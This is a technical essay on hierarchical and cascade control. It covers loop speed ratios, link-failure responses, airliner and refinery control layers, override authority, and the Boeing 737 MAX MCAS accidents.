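Grip control shows how a local loop can act without disturbing the layer above. In *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping*, Ayral, Aloui and Grossard (2026) built a reflex layer for a four-fingered gripper. A finger holds an object without slipping as long as the sideways force on it stays below the friction coefficient times the squeezing force. If each of two fingers carries 3 N of weight and the coefficient is 0.5, each has to squeeze with at least 6 N. If the surface becomes wet and the coefficient falls to 0.4, each needs at least 7.5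 N.

When both fingers squeeze harder by the same amount, the extra forces cancel and the object stays where it is. The gripper's controller does the same with all its fingers. It chooses extra forces that produce no net push or twist on the object, and adds them to the forces commanded by the higher-level controller. The sensors detected slip after about 20 milliseconds, and the researchers calculate a total response time of about 30 milliseconds. If the grip allows no such combination of forces, the reflex layer does not act, and a higher level of control has to arrange a new grip.

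### How far apart the speeds should be

An inner loop takes time to reach each new set point. Suppose it reduces the difference between its output w and its set point s at a rate ωᵢ, so that dw/dt = ωᵢ(s − w). For a set point that varies as a sine wave of frequency ω, the output is the set point divided by 1 + jω/ωᵢ, where j is the square root of −1. The angle of that number is the lag, arctan(ω/ωᵢ). At the outer loop's own speed ωₒ, the inner loop therefore takes

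arctan(ωₒ/ωᵢ)

from the outer loop's phase margin.

| Inner speed ÷ outer speed | Lag that the inner loop adds | What remains of a 60-degree margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 15° |
| 3 | 18° | 42° |
| 5 | 11° | 49° |
| 10 | 6° | 54° |

Textbooks recommend ratios in this range. Skogestad sets the minimum at 4 and prefers 10, citing Shinskey for a minimum of 4 and two other textbooks for a minimum of 5. In APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control*, from a process-control course, a ratio of 3 is acceptable and 10 is not required.

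Skogestad derives the 4 from a model with no delay. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the time constants of the outer and inner loops, where a time constant is the time a loop needs to complete 63 per cent of a change. The behaviour of the two together depends on the solutions of

τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

The response oscillates if the solutions are complex numbers. They are real when τ₁² ≥ 4τ₁τ₂, or equivalently when τ₁/τ₂ ≥ 4. A ratio somewhat below 4 causes little oscillation. At a ratio of 3, the same model overshoots a new target by less than half a per cent.

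A larger ratio leaves room for equipment to change. If wear halves the gain of the inner process and a change in operating conditions raises the gain of the outer one by half, the inner loop becomes half as fast and the outer loop one and a half times as fast, so the ratio falls to a third. A ratio of 4 becomes 1.3, which is well inside the range where the loops disturb each other, while a ratio of 10 becomes 3.3. However, a larger ratio makes the outer loop slower, and each additional layer multiplies the slowdown.

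When the loops' speeds are too close, the outer controller changes the set point before the inner loop has reached the last one. It measures too little effect and moves the set point further, so the effect is too large once the inner loop catches up. *Cascade Control Perspective Tips*, in the trade magazine Control Global, describes the result as bursts of oscillation. Its remedies include slowing the outer loop, speeding up the inner one, and feeding the inner loop's measurement back into the outer controller so that its calculation does not run ahead of the inner loop. It also suggests that a single loop may be better if the inner loop is slow and brings no other benefit. Skogestad's alternative is one controller that uses both measurements and whose parts the engineer designs together.

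None of this is a problem for the hand on the moon, because its inner loop, at 52 radians per second, is about 260 times as fast as its outer loop, at 0.2, and adds only a fifth of a degree of phase lag.

### When the link fails

If an operator controls every movement directly, a broken link breaks the only control loop. In a cascade, the inner loop keeps running when the link fails, so the designer has to decide in advance what target it should follow.

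The lower computer also needs a way to detect the failure. Usually the upper computer sends a message at regular intervals, and the lower one restarts a timer after each message. A constant delay does not change the interval between messages, so the timer can be short even on a long link. It has to allow for variation in the delay, or it will raise false alarms. Meanwhile, the operator cannot tell whether the last command arrived.

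The simplest response to losing contact is to hold the last set point. This suits a position or a grip force, since the arm stays still and keeps hold of the rock, but it suits a speed poorly. Operators in NASA's simulated lunar driving studies often cruised at 1 to 1.5 km/h, and a rover that held 1.5 km/h would travel 25 metres in the next minute with no operator watching for craters.

The machine can also continue with instructions it already has. This is normal practice for the Curiosity rover on Mars, which is about 13 minutes away by radio. Jalopnik's *The Next Lunar Rover Might Be Driven From 238,900 Miles Away* describes how the rover receives its commands in carefully planned sequences. The risk is that the machine meets a situation the sequence doesn't cover. If the link had broken, SUPERMAN's nut routine could have gone on turning a stuck nut indefinitely.

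A machine goes to a safe state by abandoning its task for a condition the designer has judged harmless. A rover usually stops, but an aircraft in flight cannot. An arm holding a load should lock its joints and keep its grip, since cutting all power might drop the load. Designers can combine the responses, for example by letting the machine finish its current movement, hold its position and shut down only after a longer time without a signal.

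Reconnection can also be hazardous if the controller includes the growing term that removes lasting errors. Suppose the link fails while the hand is 5 cm from its target, and this term adds 0.01 cm per second to the command, every second, for each centimetre of error. After a minute without the link, the term has reached 3 cm per second, and the hand would lurch when the link returned. Engineers call this buildup windup. Skogestad recommends that a controller compare the command it calculates with the one actually in force, and use the difference to limit the term's growth.

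### Who sets the goals

The delay would limit a program on the earth to the same 0.2 radians per second as a person there, but it would not limit an astronaut standing beside the arm. The calculation is therefore a reason to put the fast loops near the task, but it does not determine whether a person or a computer should choose their targets.

Existing systems differ in which decisions they leave to people. He et al. leave the choice of rock and destination to the operator, and their arm does nothing until the operator confirms. Skogestad notes that people often make the decisions above the lowest control layer in process plants, though his review covers only automatic control. In both cases, a slow layer sends targets to a fast one.

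Delay does limit when an operator can make a decision. If a rover begins to tip, the decision to drop its load may have to come within a second, so an operator on Earth can make it only in advance, as a rule stored on the rover. NASA's drivers similarly shifted some of their work to the vehicle. At delays of 6 and 8 seconds, they made more noticeable use of cruise control, which held the speed they chose while they steered. They had also had more training than the drivers in the earlier study at 0 and 4 seconds, so the delay may not be the only reason.

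## Systems with more than two layers of control

The smallest cascade has one slow loop and one fast loop, and engineers can add layers above or below them. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the hierarchy "may be recursive", with more levels of computers than their diagram shows. To add a layer at the top, a designer connects the upper computer to another computer, which supplies the goals that a person used to enter. To add one at the bottom, the designer sends a set point to a small loop around a motor instead of sending a signal straight to the motor. SUPERMAN had such a loop at each joint of its arm, so it had three levels of control (the operator, the minicomputer and the joint circuits) with only one computer.

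Sheridan and Hennessy place two subsystems on different levels if control passes between them in only one direction. They also borrow a rule from a 1981 paper by Rasmussen and Lind that the reason for a decision lies one level up and the means of carrying it out lie one level down. For example, an airliner's elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that tilts the nose) may move because the autopilot has commanded a pitch angle. The reason for that angle is a target altitude, and the reason for the altitude is a route that the crew entered.

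### An airliner

The lowest layer of an airliner's control system moves the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail. On the Boeing 777, four units called actuator control electronics hold the surfaces at their commanded positions with analogue feedback circuits (Bartley, 2001, *Boeing B-777*). Three digital flight computers above them calculate those positions from the movements of the pilot's wheel, column and pedals. The autopilot's computers can send in their own commands. When they do, motors move the wheel and column so that the pilots can see what the autopilot is doing.

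Clinedinst, Debure and colleagues (1988), in *Advanced Transport Operating System Software Upgrade*, describe the timing of similar work on NASA's Boeing 737 research aircraft. One program sent commands to the rudder, ailerons and elevator every 10 milliseconds and read the aircraft's rotation rates and accelerations. Another ran every 50 milliseconds to calculate the surface commands, determine the system's mode and compare the aircraft's position with the planned path. A third handled the crew's route entries, the slower part of the navigation and the wind estimate. It had no fixed rate and ran in the time the others left over. Because the processor always ran the waiting program with the highest priority, a pilot who entered a long route could not delay the commands to the elevator.

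For the same research programme, Broussard and Halyo (1984), in *Investigation, Development, and Application of Optimal Output Feedback Theory*, designed an outer loop and tested it in simulation. Their inner loop, taken from an earlier design that had passed flight tests, reads gyroscopes and accelerometers 20 times a second and steadies the aircraft's fast motions. The outer loop reads attitude and position either 5 or 20 times a second and keeps the aircraft on a curved path through waypoints from the pilot or a flight schedule. Broussard and Halyo avoided the usual method of optimal control, which connects every state of the aircraft to every actuator, because it would have altered the inner loop and blurred the line between the two layers. Physics did not require this division, and they kept it partly to preserve the tested inner loop.

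An outer loop responds slowly, so it can run at as few as 5 updates a second. At that rate, the computer holds each command for 0.2 seconds, which adds an average delay of about 0.1 seconds. In a path-following loop that works at 0.2 radians per second, this delay adds a phase lag of about 1 degree. In a stabilising loop at 3 radians per second, it would add 17 degrees, more than a quarter of a 60-degree phase margin. Updating the stabilising loop 20 times a second would reduce this lag to 4 degrees.

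Above the autopilot is the flight management system. As Walter, in *Flight Management Systems*, explains, the crew gives it a route, or the airline sends one by data link, and the system calculates a path with a height, speed and time for each point. It then compares the aircraft's position with the path and calculates a roll command:

roll command = a × distance from the path + b × error in direction + planned bank angle

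The planned bank angle is zero on a straight leg. If a is 0.05 degrees per metre, an aircraft flying parallel to the path and 100 metres to its right gets a command to bank 5 degrees to the left. The layer below receives this bank angle and does not need the route.

The flight management system has to calculate much further ahead than the loops below it. At 120 metres per second and a bank of 25 degrees, a turn has a radius of v²/(g tan 25°), or about 3.1 km. To change course by 90 degrees, the aircraft has to start turning 3.1 km, or 26 seconds, before the waypoint, and a little earlier to allow for rolling into the bank.

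The crew can spend hours choosing a route but may have only seconds to deal with a fault. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (1965), allowed pilots three seconds to respond to an autopilot malfunction in climb, cruise and descent, and one second on low approaches. A fault that rolled the aircraft at 5 degrees per second would bank it 15 degrees in three seconds and 5 degrees in one.

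| Layer | Input | Output | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator loops | Commanded and measured positions of the control surfaces | Hydraulic movement of the surfaces | Continuously on the 777 (Bartley); new commands every 10 ms on NASA's 737 (Clinedinst and colleagues) |
| Stabilising loop | Rotation rates and accelerations; commands from above | Surface commands | 20 times a second (Broussard and Halyo) |
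| Autopilot | Attitude, position and speed; the path | Commands to the stabilising loop | 5 or 20 times a second (Broussard and Halyo) |
| Flight management system | Route and estimated position | Path, target speeds, and roll, pitch and thrust commands | Path guidance every 50 ms; route entries when the processor is free (Clinedinst and colleagues) |
| Crew | Displays; instructions from air traffic control | Route and modes | 1 to 3 s for a fault (FAA); minutes to hours for a route |

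A control loop can respond far more slowly than its computer calculates. For example, NASA's 737 calculated its path guidance as often as its control laws, although an airliner drifts off a path much more slowly than it rolls.

*Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems (2019)* describes a small helicopter-like drone whose nested control loops work at about 40 radians per second for rotation rate, 5 to 10 for attitude and 1 to 2 for movement through the air. At the middle of each range, each loop is about five times as fast as the one around it, within the 4 to 10 times that control engineers recommend. The electronics that drive the motors run open loop, but the rotation-rate loop partly corrects for a weak motor because it responds when the drone's rotation differs from its target.

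In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning (2026)*, the outer loops of a simulated autopilot are three to five times slower than the inner ones. The inner pitch-rate loop reaches 90 per cent of a new target in 0.06 seconds. The outer loop that controls upward acceleration takes 0.16 to 0.20 seconds to do the same, overshoots by 15 to 26 per cent and needs 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to settle. The small difference in speed may contribute to the overshoot, but it is probably not the only cause, because the pitch-rate loop overshoots by 26 per cent on its own.

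### A process plant

In a refinery, a furnace that heats oil might have four nested loops. A supervisory computer chooses the temperature at which the oil should leave. A temperature controller compares this with the measured temperature and sets a target for the fuel flow. A flow controller adjusts its command to the fuel valve until the flow meets the target, and a positioner on the valve moves the stem to the commanded opening. Suppose these loops take 10 minutes, 1 minute, 5 seconds and 1 second to make most of a correction. If the pressure in the fuel line drops, the flow controller opens the valve further within seconds, before the furnace has cooled much.

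Programmable controllers, which are rugged industrial computers, run the flow and temperature loops. They typically read their sensors, calculate and update their outputs in a cycle lasting from a few milliseconds to a tenth of a second. As in the 737, this cycle is much shorter than the loops' response time. In Skogestad's diagrams of chemical plants, the timescale is seconds for basic control, minutes for supervisory control, about an hour for optimising one part of the plant, a day for optimising the site and weeks for scheduling.

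| Layer | Input | Output | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and valves | Physical quantities; commanded valve openings | Measurements; movement of the valves | Under a second to several seconds |
| Programmable controllers | Measurements and set points | Valve commands | Seconds to minutes |
| Supervisory computers | Many measurements; limits on equipment and product quality | Set points for the controllers | Minutes |
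| Operators | Displays, alarms and production targets | Set points, modes, starts and stops | Minutes to hours |
| Optimisation and scheduling | Orders, prices and stocks | Production targets | Hours to weeks |

The time scales of adjacent layers in Skogestad's diagram differ by a factor of between about 7 and 60, generally more than in the drone. Large vessels of liquid change temperature and composition slowly, and software that looks for the cheapest operating point often has to wait until the plant has settled before it can calculate a meaningful result. The upper layers are also slow enough for an operator to check a new production target before passing it on, which would be impossible for a pitch command that the next layer needs within a fraction of a second.

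### Other accounts of layered control

In the late 1970s, the American control engineer George Saridis divided intelligent machines into levels of organisation, coordination and execution. Under his rule, precision increases as intelligence decreases from the top level to the bottom. For example, if the top level picks one of sixteen routines every 10 seconds, each choice carries 4 bits, or 0.4 bits per second. If a joint at the bottom can take any of about 1,000 positions and receives a new target 100 times a second, its targets carry about 1,000 bits per second, or 2,500 times as much.

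Saridis later tried to derive the rule from information theory. He argued, roughly, that a machine produces the knowledge a task needs by applying intelligence to stored data, so if the required flow of knowledge is constant, a level with more data needs less intelligence. Designers have no general reason to expect a constant flow. The precision required of a layer can also change with the task. According to Walter, a flight management system must by default know the aircraft's position within 12 nautical miles over an ocean out of range of radio beacons, and within half a nautical mile on approach.

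James Albus, an engineer at the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology), developed a reference model in which each level has its own sensor processing, model of the world and way of breaking a task into smaller ones. He proposed that each level should plan about ten times as far ahead as the one below it, at a resolution about ten times coarser. In a version for unmanned military vehicles, the lowest level plans about 50 milliseconds ahead, and the next three plan about half a second, 5 seconds and a minute ahead.

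A version of Albus's model that he and his colleagues wrote with NASA for space robots let a human operator enter commands at any level. Airliners also work this way. On NASA's 737, the crew could enter a route at one panel and select an autopilot mode at another. Albus's model therefore fits supervisory control better than a strict chain in which the person gives commands only to the top computer.

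Roboticists often use a simpler scheme with three layers, in which a deliberator forms a plan, a sequencer turns the plan into actions, and a controller runs basic movements (Chen, Schott and Zhong, *TypeGo*, 2026). In 1998 the computer scientist Erann Gat distinguished the layers by the memory they need. The controller keeps almost none, the sequencer keeps a record of what has happened so far, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future. On this account, a program that turns a nut until it comes free belongs in the middle layer, however quickly it runs, because it has to keep track of which step it has reached.

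Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at MIT, extends the hierarchy beyond the machine to companies, regulators and legislatures. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021) summarise her theory in *Interaction Theory of Hazard-Target System*. Each level imposes safety constraints on the level below, and accidents follow when a level does not enforce them adequately. Unlike a set point, a constraint only rules out some states. For example, requiring a train's doors to stay closed while it is moving leaves the driver free to choose the speed. Each controller, whether a program or a person, also needs a model of what it controls.

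The three-second allowance for pilots is one such constraint. The regulator does not control the aircraft directly, but manufacturers who follow the guidance have to limit what a faulty autopilot can do in that time. A later circular in the same series, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), covers autopilots, automatic thrust control, the displays that give pilots steering cues, and the interactions of all these with the stabilising functions below them. Leveson's structure therefore includes a loop that responds over years or decades. Control theory helps less with this slow loop because nobody can write equations for how a company responds to a rule, so her theory can be used to look for missing constraints but not to calculate a stable gain.

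### Layers that do not wait for a plan

In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT (not the Brooks who built SUPERMAN), objected to the way most researchers organised mobile robots. Signals in those robots passed through five stages in turn: perception, building a model of the world, planning, carrying out the plan and driving the motors. If each stage took 0.2 seconds, the robot would respond a second late. By the formula for a 60-degree margin, a loop with that delay can work at only 0.5 radians per second, compared with 10 for a direct link with a delay of 0.05 seconds.

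Brooks proposed an alternative called the subsumption architecture, in which every layer connects sensors to motors by itself. The lowest layer of his robot used sonar to avoid obstacles. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places. A higher layer could replace or block some of the signals inside a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so the robot would still avoid obstacles if all the higher layers failed.

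His criticism applies more to the chain of stages than to a cascade, because every loop in a cascade has its own sensor. But a flow controller must be given a set point, whereas a layer that avoids obstacles has a permanent goal and works without commands. The slip reflex in Ayral and colleagues' gripper works the same way, and a layer above it chooses the normal forces.

Longer tasks are harder to build with subsumption. To fetch a part from another room, a robot must remember where the part is, because its sensors do not yet detect it. A designer who adds layers must also know which signals to block inside the older ones, which becomes difficult as layers accumulate. Gat argued that progress with subsumption had stalled for reasons like these. The three-layer scheme keeps fast reactive loops at the bottom and restores a planner at the top. TypeGo, which uses language models as planners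 for a four-legged robot, adds a separate reflex layer. A user's rule, such as stepping back half a metre when something comes within 20 cm, becomes a short program that runs without waiting for the planners. Chen and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds of overhead for handling a reflex, while a capable language model can take seconds to answer.

### Loops that people and machines share

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods raised a different objection in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005): assigning each loop to one component, with the person at the top and the machine at the bottom, misdescribes the work. They treat a person and a machine as a single system in which loops at several levels run at the same time. Hollnagel's four levels are tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting. A car driver tracks a speed and a position in the lane, regulates the distance to other cars, monitors the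 progress of the journey and targets a destination. When the driver switches on cruise control, the car tracks the speed but the driver still steers, so they share tracking, the fastest level.

On NASA's 737, one program contained control laws, mode logic and path guidance, which belong to different layers. Sheridan and Hennessy themselves draw the human supervisor in three loops. In the shortest, the person watches the process and adjusts set points. In the next, the person interrupts the automation and gives it new instructions. In the longest, the person learns from experience and plans better. The international standard IEC 62264, which covers the connection between plant control and business systems, gives adjacent levels overlapping time frames.

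A defender of layers can answer that each row of a table like the ones above is a function that different components may perform at different times. The limits on speed still hold whichever component closes the loop, but an engineer has to repeat the analysis for every mode. When an airliner's autopilot is on, a computer closes the attitude loop within a fraction of a second. In manual flight, the pilot closes it at the speed of human reactions, so the path loop around it has to be slower.

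### Distance between layers and loss of control

Sheridan and Hennessy conjecture that the probability of losing control through an inappropriate action rises with the number of levels between the top and the bottom, the span of control, and the time actions take to have an effect. They add that subordinates may prevent this loss of control by exercising local control and interpreting global commands. Their report gives no data for the conjecture. Because the conjecture combines several variables, a comparison between a refinery and an airliner, for example, could not separate the effect of the levels from the effect of slower equipment.

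If only the top level can correct an error, delay alone makes the error grow in proportion to the number of steps between top and bottom. Suppose a signal takes half a second to pass from one level to the next. The round trip takes 1 second with one step and 4 seconds with four. A 60-degree margin then allows gains of about 0.52 and 0.13 per second, respectively. A steady drag of 1 cm per second, like that of the cable in the previous section, would leave a robot's hand about 2 cm off target with one step and 8 cm with four.

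If the bottom level measures the hand's position and corrects it locally with a delay of 10 milliseconds, the same drag moves the hand about 0.2 mm, regardless of the number of levels above. For disturbances that the bottom level can measure, the calculation therefore supports both the conjecture and its exception.

Designers already rely on lower levels of control for tasks that need a fast response. According to Bartley, the 777's control laws react much faster than an alert pilot, which allowed Boeing to make the control surfaces smaller than a conventional aircraft would need. Sheridan and Hennessy describe nuclear power plants in which electronic systems insert control rods and inject coolant when conditions become extreme, while operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures.

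Local control cannot correct a mistake in the command itself, such as pressing the wrong button in SUPERMAN's sorting task. A level with more information has to correct it, and extra layers slow that correction. If the lowest loop works at 52 radians per second and each of the four loops above it is four times slower than the one below, the top loop works at 0.2 radians per second and needs about 5 seconds to remove most of an error. If each is ten times slower, the top loop needs about three minutes.

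Interpreting a command locally can also introduce mistakes. SUPERMAN's nut routine, for example, would make one if it missed a nut and took it for a free one. A subordinate that decides how to carry out a broad command needs a model good enough to recognise such cases, and the supervisor may not find out when the model is wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that levels in these systems are loosely coupled, so what happens on one level is hidden from another. They consider this efficient in normal operation, but in abnormal conditions it can leave a supervisor struggling to work out what state the system is in.

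## Authority: which layer can overrule which

Diagrams of supervisory control usually show one arrow from the person to the human-interactive computer and another from that computer to each task-interactive computer. Each arrow combines four kinds of authority, which different layers can hold.

| Authority over | What its holder can do | Airliner on autopilot | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Choose what the system should achieve | The airline and crew choose a destination | Passengers choose a floor |
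| Set points and modes | Choose the targets and rules that the loops follow | The crew and the flight management system choose altitude, speed and path | A program chooses the order of stops |
| Limits | Rule out some commands, whoever gives them | Flight control computers restrict bank and pitch | A switch on the door keeps the drive motor off |
| The actuator | Move the machine | Actuator loops move the control surfaces | Motor circuits move the cabin and the doors |

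A person can hold authority over goals while a lower-level computer holds authority over the actuator. An airliner's crew can go hours without touching the flight controls and still decide where to land. The reverse occurs with the airliner's collision-avoidance computer. When another aircraft comes too close, the computer chooses whether to climb or descend and displays the instruction, and on most aircraft the pilots move the controls.

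### Permission in advance

A supervisor who cannot approve every movement has to approve movements in groups. Sheridan and Hennessy call this blanket authorisation. An operator started SUPERMAN's nut routine with one button press, which authorised every later grip, turn and pull. The routine limited the force of each grip but not the number of cycles.

A limit on each action does not limit the total. Suppose a computer may close a valve by up to 5 per cent of its travel in one adjustment, and may make one adjustment a minute. It can then shut a fully open valve in 20 minutes. To prevent this, a designer has to cap the sum of the adjustments or require a new approval after a certain number of them.

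An interlock blocks a command unless some condition holds. For example, the Boeing 737's autopilot will not engage while a pilot is pushing on the control wheel, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on a 737 MAX crash by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation board. Interlocks can also restrain a computer. Once a 737 passes 84 knots on its take-off run, the automatic throttle loses power to the motors that move the thrust levers. It cannot move them again until the aircraft is more than 800 feet above the airfield and at least 10 seconds have passed since lift-off. A software function and a separate hardware function remove the power.

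An override cancels or replaces another layer's command. A 737 pilot who pushes hard enough on the column disconnects the autopilot. A lift attendant can override the closing of the doors with the "door open" button, but has no button to send the lift off with its doors open. Pressing "door open" by mistake delays the passengers by a few seconds, so designers can make the button easy to use.

The reactor safeguards from the previous section act before the operators do, inserting rods that contain boron, which absorbs neutrons and so stops the chain reaction. Sheridan and Hennessy report that people were then believed to be far better than any computer at optimising in non-routine circumstances, partly because engineers could not write equations for those circumstances. The safeguards can stop the reaction without such equations because stopping it is almost always the safe thing to do.

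Operators can override automatic safeguards too early. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, coolant injection started automatically, and within minutes the operators reduced it because they misjudged how much water the reactor held. Much of the core melted. Designers in several countries now aim for plants that need no operator action for a set period after an accident begins, often 30 minutes. This gives operators time to work out what has happened, although it does not stop them from intervening sooner.

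### Shared control, traded control and takeover

Sheridan's laboratory distinguished two ways of dividing a task. In shared control, the person and the computer work on it at the same time, and the computer relieves the person of some work or extends what the person can do. In traded control, one of them does the whole task until the other takes over. The computer may replace the person or back the person up.

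Shared control needs a rule for combining commands, and simply averaging them can be dangerous. Suppose a driver and a computer both see an obstacle ahead. The driver steers 10 degrees to the left and the computer 10 degrees to the right. Either command would avoid the obstacle, but their average would send the car straight into it.

Under traded control, the arm can move suddenly when control is transferred. When an operator interrupted one of SUPERMAN's routines by pulling on the master arm, the slave arm was usually in a different position. If one joint of the master was 40 degrees away from the same joint of the slave, connecting the two arms immediately would have made the slave swing towards the master, perhaps with a nut in its jaws.

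SUPERMAN therefore entered a transition state called TAKEOVER, which lasted until the two arms matched. The operator could then return to standby, where manual control was available, or let the routine continue. To only halt the arm, the operator could press STOP, which did not require the arms to match.

A designer can avoid the mismatch by moving the person's control along with the machine, as the motors on the 777's wheel and column do while the autopilot flies. Alternatively, the computer can count the person's movements from the moment of takeover. If the master is at m₀ and the slave at s₀ at that moment, and the master is now at m, the slave's target is

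s₀ + (m − m₀)

The target starts at the slave's own position, so the slave does not jump. The two arms remain 40 degrees apart, which makes the slave harder to steer by feel. The computer can remove this offset gradually, adding a movement of only 2 degrees per second if it does so over 20 seconds.

When an automatic controller takes over from a person, its first command should match the person's last one, which process engineers call bumpless transfer. Suppose a cruise control adds 4 units of throttle for each km/h the car is below its target speed, plus an integral term that builds up over time to remove lasting errors. A driver holding the throttle at 110 units, 3 km/h below the target, switches on the cruise control. The error contributes 12 units, so the integral term has to start at 98. If it started at zero, the throttle would drop from 110 units to 12.

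These methods match positions and signals, but the new controller may still not know what the old one was doing or why. To address this, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose a design concept in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* in which the person and the automation work in parallel at different levels, such as goals and plans. When the automation can no longer do all of its part, it consults the person and presents what it knows in a suitable form.

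### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Many modern airliners have envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within a safe range of speeds, angles and loads. With hard limits, pilots cannot leave this range using the normal controls. On the Airbus A320, the flight computers in their normal mode limit the bank angle to 67 degrees and the load factor, which is lift divided by weight, to 2.5, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. Soft limits discourage pilots from leaving the range but do not stop them. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further.

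The case for soft limits is that an emergency may justify damaging the aircraft. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew recovered at a load factor of about 5, which damaged the tail, but they landed safely. The case for hard limits is that a pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back and get the maximum performance the aircraft can safely deliver. Hard limits might also have prevented the 747 from rolling over.

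An aircraft pulling out of a dive at speed v with load factor n follows a curve with a radius of about v²/((n − 1)g). In a 30-degree dive at 150 metres per second, it loses about 205 metres during the pull-out at a load factor of 2.5, and about 123 metres at 3.5. Exceeding a limit of 2.5 by that much therefore saves about 80 metres. But a pilot who starts pulling one second later for fear of overloading the wings loses another 75 metres. Whether to let pilots exceed the limit depends on which is more common, hesitation or a real need for more than 2.5, which can't be worked out from these figures.

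Hard limits also depend on correct measurements. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 over the Indian Ocean pitched down sharply twice, injuring more than 100 people. Its computers had acted on false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had three sources for this measurement, but the software failed to reject false spikes from one of them.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

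A 737 pilot controls pitch in two ways. The column moves the elevators, and switches on the control wheel run an electric motor that tilts the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots tilt the stabiliser, which is called trimming, so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the column.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explains that these engines made the column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that trimmed the nose down at high angles of attack, but only in manual flight with the flaps up.

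The aircraft had two flight control computers and two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, using only the sensor on its own side. In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speeds, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two full activations were enough to reach the stop.

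MCAS could also act repeatedly. The software reset when a pilot used the trim switches, and if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again from wherever the stabiliser was. Like the computer with the valve, its design limited each action but not the total. According to KNKT, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would trim back fully each time.

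The crew had several ways to respond:

| Action | Effect | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the column | Raises the elevators. Outside MCAS operation, it also stops nose-down trim | Boeing had disabled the stop function while MCAS was active, and the elevators could not balance a large error in trim |
| Use the trim switches | Stops MCAS and trims the nose up | The switches also reset MCAS, and a short press corrected only part of the movement |
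| Use the cutout switches | Removes power from the trim motor, after which pilots turn a wheel by hand | Pilots had to recognise a "runaway stabiliser", which normally moves without stopping, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts |

The repetition would also have stopped if the pilots had left the trim switches alone, because MCAS would not have reset. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew manual, with the FAA's agreement, so the pilots had no reason to know this.

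Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the left computer was running MCAS. On the previous flight, the same fault had set off MCAS 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew used the cutout switches. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had pointed out that the aircraft was diving. When the captain switched the motor back on, the nose went down again, so he cut the power a second time and the crew trimmed by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta. His written report did not mention the cutout or the manual trimming.

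On the accident flight, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes while the captain was flying. He kept control by trimming the nose back up each time. He then asked the first officer to take over, and six seconds later the first officer replied, "I have control." The trim indicator stood at 5.4 units, where one unit is one degree and zero is the nose-down stop. The table shows what followed.

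| MCAS trims nose down | First officer trims nose up | Trim reading | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 | Not stated |
| 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 before the last correction | 93 lb |

MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds in these four cycles and the first officer for 10. MCAS also ran the motor faster, at about 0.27 degrees per second, than the pilots' switches did with the flaps up. Earlier in the flight, the captain had needed eight seconds to gain 1.6 units, or 0.2 per second. At that rate, it takes about 12 seconds to undo a 2.5-degree movement that MCAS makes in 9. The pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds (47 kg), against a regulatory limit of 75 pounds for short periods.

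KNKT traces the design to Boeing's safety assessment, which followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds. On the accident flight, the captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds, but he didn't use the trim switches until MCAS had run for 10 seconds. In the simulator, Boeing had tested an unintended activation only up to 0.6 degrees and had not simulated repeated activations or the false sensor reading that caused them.

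Boeing rated the failure as "major" in normal flight. Regulations allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million, and meeting that stricter limit in practice generally requires two sensors. KNKT estimated about one sensor failure per million hours, which was rare enough for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA required crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure under certain conditions. Regulators had airlines pass on specific instructions about the stabiliser but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigation, as quoted by AirInsight (2019), described the control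 forces as "physically unmanageable by both flight crew members". But the US National Transportation Safety Board wrote, in comments reported by Aviation Week, that the crew could have recovered by properly applying the procedures of the time.

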